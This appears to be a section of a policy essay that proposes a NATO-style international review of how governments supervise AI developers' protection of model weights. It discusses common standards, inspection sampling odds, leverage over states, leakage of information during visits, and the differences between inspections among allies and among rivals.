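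States could practise this kind of checking on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre to confirm where restricted chips are. It also proposes that accredited auditors review whether exporters have checked their customers properly. The second method, which the paper rates as not invasive, resembles NATO's approach because the auditor examines somebody else's checking. Neither method includes enforcement, so if auditors suspected a violation, the authorities would have to investigate and then enforce the rules.

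Other researchers focus on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to monitor all traffic across this connection without a processor that both sides must trust. It does not settle which work an agreement should allow or whether the declared work complies. Stolen weights would also cross this connection unless a thief carried them out on a drive, so similar equipment might help investigate a theft.

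*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track chips and enforce limits on them. It considers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial problems as well as sovereignty, which is also the main restriction on NATO's inspectors.

None of these proposals takes NATO's inspections as its model. Trager and colleagues drew on aviation, shipping and finance, as did *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The later papers refer more often to nuclear inspections. NATO's secrecy may be part of the reason, since ICAO publishes scores that researchers can study but the NATO Office of Security doesn't.

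## How a NATO-style review of AI oversight would work, and where it would fail

No government is publicly known to have inspected how another government supervises its AI developers, so a design for such a review has to borrow from NATO's. It would include a common standard, a national authority that carries out its own inspections, a visiting team, and a way to report the findings. The team would assess how well the host state makes its developers protect their model weights from theft.

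### The common standard

RAND's security levels describe the attackers a system should stop, so inspectors can't check them directly. A usable standard would turn the chosen level into requirements that an inspector can settle by comparing records. For example, a developer might have to:

- list every device that holds unreleased weights, as the EU's code already asks of its signatories;
- have two people approve any transfer of weights out of a secure area;
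- cancel departing employees' access on their last day;
- hire specialists to attack its systems once a year, and keep proof of the repairs.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A trial before foreign inspectors start counting breaches would show which requirements stop researchers from doing their jobs.

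The standard doesn't have to be public. In 2002, NATO was still withholding its security policy from the public, but every member had a copy. The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models before release reportedly puts submitted models in high-security environments, logs access in detail and limits employees' access (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A foreign inspector could check rules like these if the US government shared them in confidence.

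Agreement would be harder where the reason for a rule is secret. Suppose one government learns of an attack that can read model weights from a common type of chip. It wants every state to ban one of the chip's settings, but it can't explain why without revealing how the attack works. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could consider such a recommendation without the technical explanation, though they expect the recommendation to persuade fewer people. Allies might adopt the rule on trust, but a rival would probably suspect a trap.

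### An authority with its own inspectors

Each state would give one body the legal power to enter AI developers' premises and order developers to fix problems. RAND has described four compliance models for developers' security, and only one, a government-enforced standard for high-risk developers, clearly creates such a body. A second model authorises developers for federal use, so it covers only companies that want federal work. In the third, an industry consortium certifies companies, and in the fourth, companies regulate themselves with the government's help. Visiting inspectors could examine a consortium's certificates, but the consortium might hesitate to fail its own members.

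An authority that relied on private auditors would have to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Anthropic has proposed rules for the United States under which evaluators would be rated and assigned to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The authority would inspect every developer at least once a year, and again after a major change such as a move to a new data centre. The visitors could test the authority's reports, but they would have no equivalent of the record NATO's inspectors can start from, which is headquarters' own list of what it sent and which the inspected state can't alter. Developers create their weights themselves, so no outside sender has a record of how many copies should exist. The nearest substitutes are the records of other companies, such as a cloud provider's storage logs.

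In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training a model on 3 February and registers four copies at two sites. The national authority inspects on 10 March, finds all four and reports that the register is accurate. In June the visiting reviewers ask the cloud provider for its storage logs, which show a fifth copy at a third site. An engineer made it on 20 February for an experiment and forgot about it. The developer broke the rule that every copy must be registered, but the finding about the authority is more serious, because its inspectors only confirmed that the registered copies existed and never searched for unregistered ones.

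### The visiting team and its findings

A team of about five might include one or two people from a small permanent office, with the rest from other states' authorities. Nobody with a stake in a competing developer could join. The team would start at the national authority and then visit developers of the team's choosing, with perhaps two days' notice. The host could refuse access to a site, but the report would record the refusal. At one developer, the team would watch the national authority's inspectors at work, because inspectors can write a thorough-looking report after a superficial visit.

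Inspectors would report a developer's faults only to the developer and its national authority, since a list of uncorrected weaknesses would help a thief. They would automatically send findings about the authority to every participating state, which NATO's rules don't guarantee. The authority would report its corrections within 30 days, as the ATOMAL annex requires, and a team would return within a year to check them.

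### How much a small sample would miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has six developers with weights worth stealing. Two of them have weak security, and the team visits two of the six at random. Of the C(6,2) = 15 possible pairs, C(4,2) = 6 include no developer with weak security. The team therefore visits at least one such developer with probability 1 − 6/15, or 60 per cent.

The team also has to recognise the weakness. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so at each weak developer it visits, independently of what it finds at the other. Eight of the 15 pairs contain one weak developer and one pair contains both, so the chance of detecting a weakness is (8/15 × 0.5) + (1/15 × 0.75), or about 32 per cent. The team would therefore report no weak developer in about two reviews out of three, even though a third of the state's developers were weak.

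| Developers visited, out of six | Chance of meeting a weak one | Chance of recognising a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 32% |
| 3 | 80% | 45% |
| 4 | 93% | 57% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% |

Better inspectors can make up for fewer visits. If the team recognised 90 per cent of the weaknesses it came across, two visits would give a 55 per cent chance of detection, almost as good as four visits at the lower rate. The permanent office could measure this recognition rate by having a willing developer plant a dozen harmless faults and counting how many the team found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends a related exercise, in which testers play the adversary and look for ways to evade verification.

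The small number of AI developers also weakens the case for reviewing only the authority. When an authority supervises 600 organisations, foreign inspectors can't visit them all and have to judge the authority instead. But a team that spent two weeks at each of six developers would finish in 12 weeks, so it would have little reason to rely on the authority's paperwork. Even if each developer kept model weights at five sites, there would be only 30 sites, fewer than the 50 Czech bodies that had registries for foreign classified information in 2017.

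There are still reasons to review the authority. A team that visited all six developers would have a one-in-four chance of missing both weak ones. The authority is there all year, and only it can order repairs. It might also do less if foreign inspectors did its work, since NATO's rules allow an authority to do less at sites the alliance's inspectors have recently visited. A sensible compromise would be to visit every developer in the first review and compare the results with the authority's reports. If the reports proved reliable, later teams could visit a sample.

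### Weights belong to the developer

Originator control gives Britain a say in how the Pentagon treats a British document, but Britain has no such claim to the weights of an American company's model. It has good reason to worry that the weights will be stolen, because a thief could use the model against British hospitals, but that doesn't give its officials a right to inspect anything.

The best reply is that governments could make something else conditional on passing a review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Access to models could be made conditional in the same way, since the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government can cut foreigners off from a model it doesn't own. *Trump puts allies on notice*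 (Axios, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department kept the power to do so again and that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

The United States holds most of this leverage. It could use it to get a review of France's developers, but France would presumably be more interested in reviewing American ones. Some allies could withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need or access to the EU's market, but using these against Washington would hurt both sides. The United States would more likely admit a team because its allies had made that a condition of admitting American inspectors.

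The NATO model fits better when a developer stores weights abroad. If an American company runs a model from a data centre in Norway, it relies on Norway to protect that copy of the weights. The US government could refuse to let the copy leave the United States until Norway passed a review, much as NATO requires a partner state to pass a security survey before receiving documents.

The penalty for neglect also has to be larger when detection is less likely. Suppose a government saves $10 million a year by neglecting supervision, and a team reviews it every year. If the team has a 32 per cent chance of noticing the neglect, the government still comes out ahead unless being caught costs it more than about $31 million. At a 75 per cent chance, the threshold falls to about $13 million. Better inspections would therefore let governments rely on milder threats, which are easier to believe.

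### What a visit gives away

To judge how well a developer protects its model weights, inspectors have to learn where the copies are, who can reach them and which alarms don't work. A thief would want the same information. Inspectors might also come across training methods or government work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

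Trager and colleagues would have the national authority act as a "firewall" between the companies and international assessors. This conflicts with the sampling result, which favours visiting every developer. Visiting more sites would let assessors detect more, but it would also give them more information they could leak.

Some precautions reduce the conflict. The inspectors could read records on the host's computers without taking copies. Trager and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began using intelligence from national governments after discovering hidden nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the intelligence and punished breaches of confidentiality.

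In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) asks for a stronger safeguard, filterability. It should be technically possible to separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Suppose the inspectors want to know whether every account on a server belongs to a current employee. A program could compare the account list with the staff list and show them only the number of mismatches, without any names. Both sides would still have to trust the program and the lists.

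Daley says it is still unknown whether monitoring large-scale computing could achieve this against a hostile state. He also describes how precautions can feed mistrust. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance, and critics use those doubts to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a violation in a set of records can also extract secrets from them.

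### The pace of AI development

NATO's rules allow up to 24 months between inspections of the most sensitive sites. A developer that released a new model every three months would release eight in that time. Anthropic has proposed a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that early policy measures were at least a year out of step with AI's progress.

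One argument for the longer interval is that a security review doesn't have to examine every model. Buildings, access lists and networks probably change more slowly than the models they protect, so one visit can cover several releases. Reviewers could visit yearly and rely on reports in between. For instance, the national authority could send the other states a count of registered copies every quarter, and tell them within 15 days about any suspected theft or any move of weights to a new site. A weak authority could still send reassuring figures, as it could to the Security Bureau in the 1950s.

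Scheduled inspections cannot catch a theft in time, because a thief who has copied a model's weights has them permanently. Daley makes a similar point about banned training runs. If inspectors discover one only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened too late to prevent it. A review can make theft less likely, but to catch one in progress, a developer needs its own alarms and staff monitoring them day and night.

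The standard would also become outdated. NATO's basic text of 1955 lasted 47 years, with amendments. Scientists spent two decades testing methods for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, and Daley argues that work on AI would need short cycles and frequent revision. If the participating states decided everything by consensus, one of them could delay a rule against a new kind of attack. They might do better to agree on the aims and let a technical panel update the details every few months.

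### States with no authority to review

A team visiting the United States at the end of 2026 could report within a morning that there was no federal authority for it to review. The finding would be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about how secure the developers were.

Smaller states usually get help when a review finds problems. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would similarly lend experts to new AI regulators. A small state could also borrow inspectors permanently. The staff of its new authority would need careful vetting, because a spy like Herman Simm could use its files to learn every developer's weak points.

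Help won't solve the American problem, because the United States has chosen not to have an authority. Until that changes, a developer could invite foreign reviewers itself, just as some already let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models. Such visits might find faults, but they would check only the company, not how the government supervises it, and the company could end them at any time.

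### Allies and rivals

These objections are much easier to answer among allies.

| | Allies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | A theft from one endangers the others | Keeping dangerous models from third parties |
| Likely inspectors | Officials from the other states' authorities | A jointly governed office, if any |
| What they might see | The authority's files and every developer | The authority's rules and perhaps some summary figures |
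| Reason to admit them | Access to chips, models or weights | Equivalent access to the other side |
| Main danger | Polite reports and weak penalties | Spying, and doubts that never go away |

The United States and China each have reason to fear that the other will steal the weights of their AI models. If either let the other's officials inspect a developer's security, it would be showing a suspected thief how the weights are protected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises designers to assume that the most advanced state attackers will try to get around any verification method. In inspections between rivals, some of the inspectors might work with those attackers.

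The history of arms inspections is discouraging. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a workable arms control deal must make cheating visible without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War even though, in their account, it had nothing to hide. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses.

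Their model gives the condition for a deal that each side polices only with its own intelligence services. In slightly simplified notation, a state will refrain from secretly arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period and is revealed by its success, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the joint gain from keeping the deal, G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the chance of exposure is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. If inspections raised τ to 0.8, it would be 82 per cent. But inspections can also weaken the inspected state in any later conflict, and the inspecting state may then do better by breaking the deal. In some cases no level of access satisfies both sides.

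Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three on-site inspections a year as part of a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Rivals can watch the construction of a large data centre by satellite, but they can't tell from the images who has the administrator's password. The security of model weights is therefore harder for them to verify than the amount of computing power each side has.

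Rival states still have some interests in common. Baker and colleagues note that a state that makes only its own AI safe may weaken its industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments need only agree on which catastrophes to avoid and which warning signs should make both slow down. Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that each government is better off complying. Independent evaluators inside companies wouldn't achieve this alone, because Beijing would have no reason to believe Washington's evaluators.

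Governments may also become more willing to pay for verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that states would be willing to spend less on verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but suggested that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

A dialogue on AI safety between the two governments was among the main results of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to the channel in September. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that worries about intent, access and verification could easily derail the dialogue. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use it to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier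 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, includes "oversight-based" verification among three approaches, but says that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing.

Rival governments could start by copying only the presentations from the tripartite survey of 1952. Each government would explain which body supervises its developers, what the rules are and how often inspectors visit, without letting the other side into a data centre. They could also share information about criminal gangs that had tried to steal model weights from both. These exchanges would not prove that either side's developers were secure.

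Allies could copy the site visits as well. Trager and colleagues observe that a club of aligned states would be quicker to set up than a global organisation and more willing to share information, though states outside it would have less reason to accept its standards. Two or three governments could begin with one developer each and find out what a foreign inspector needs to see. If the United States stayed out, the other allies could still practise by inspecting one another, but the inspections would not cover most of the model weights they were worried about.
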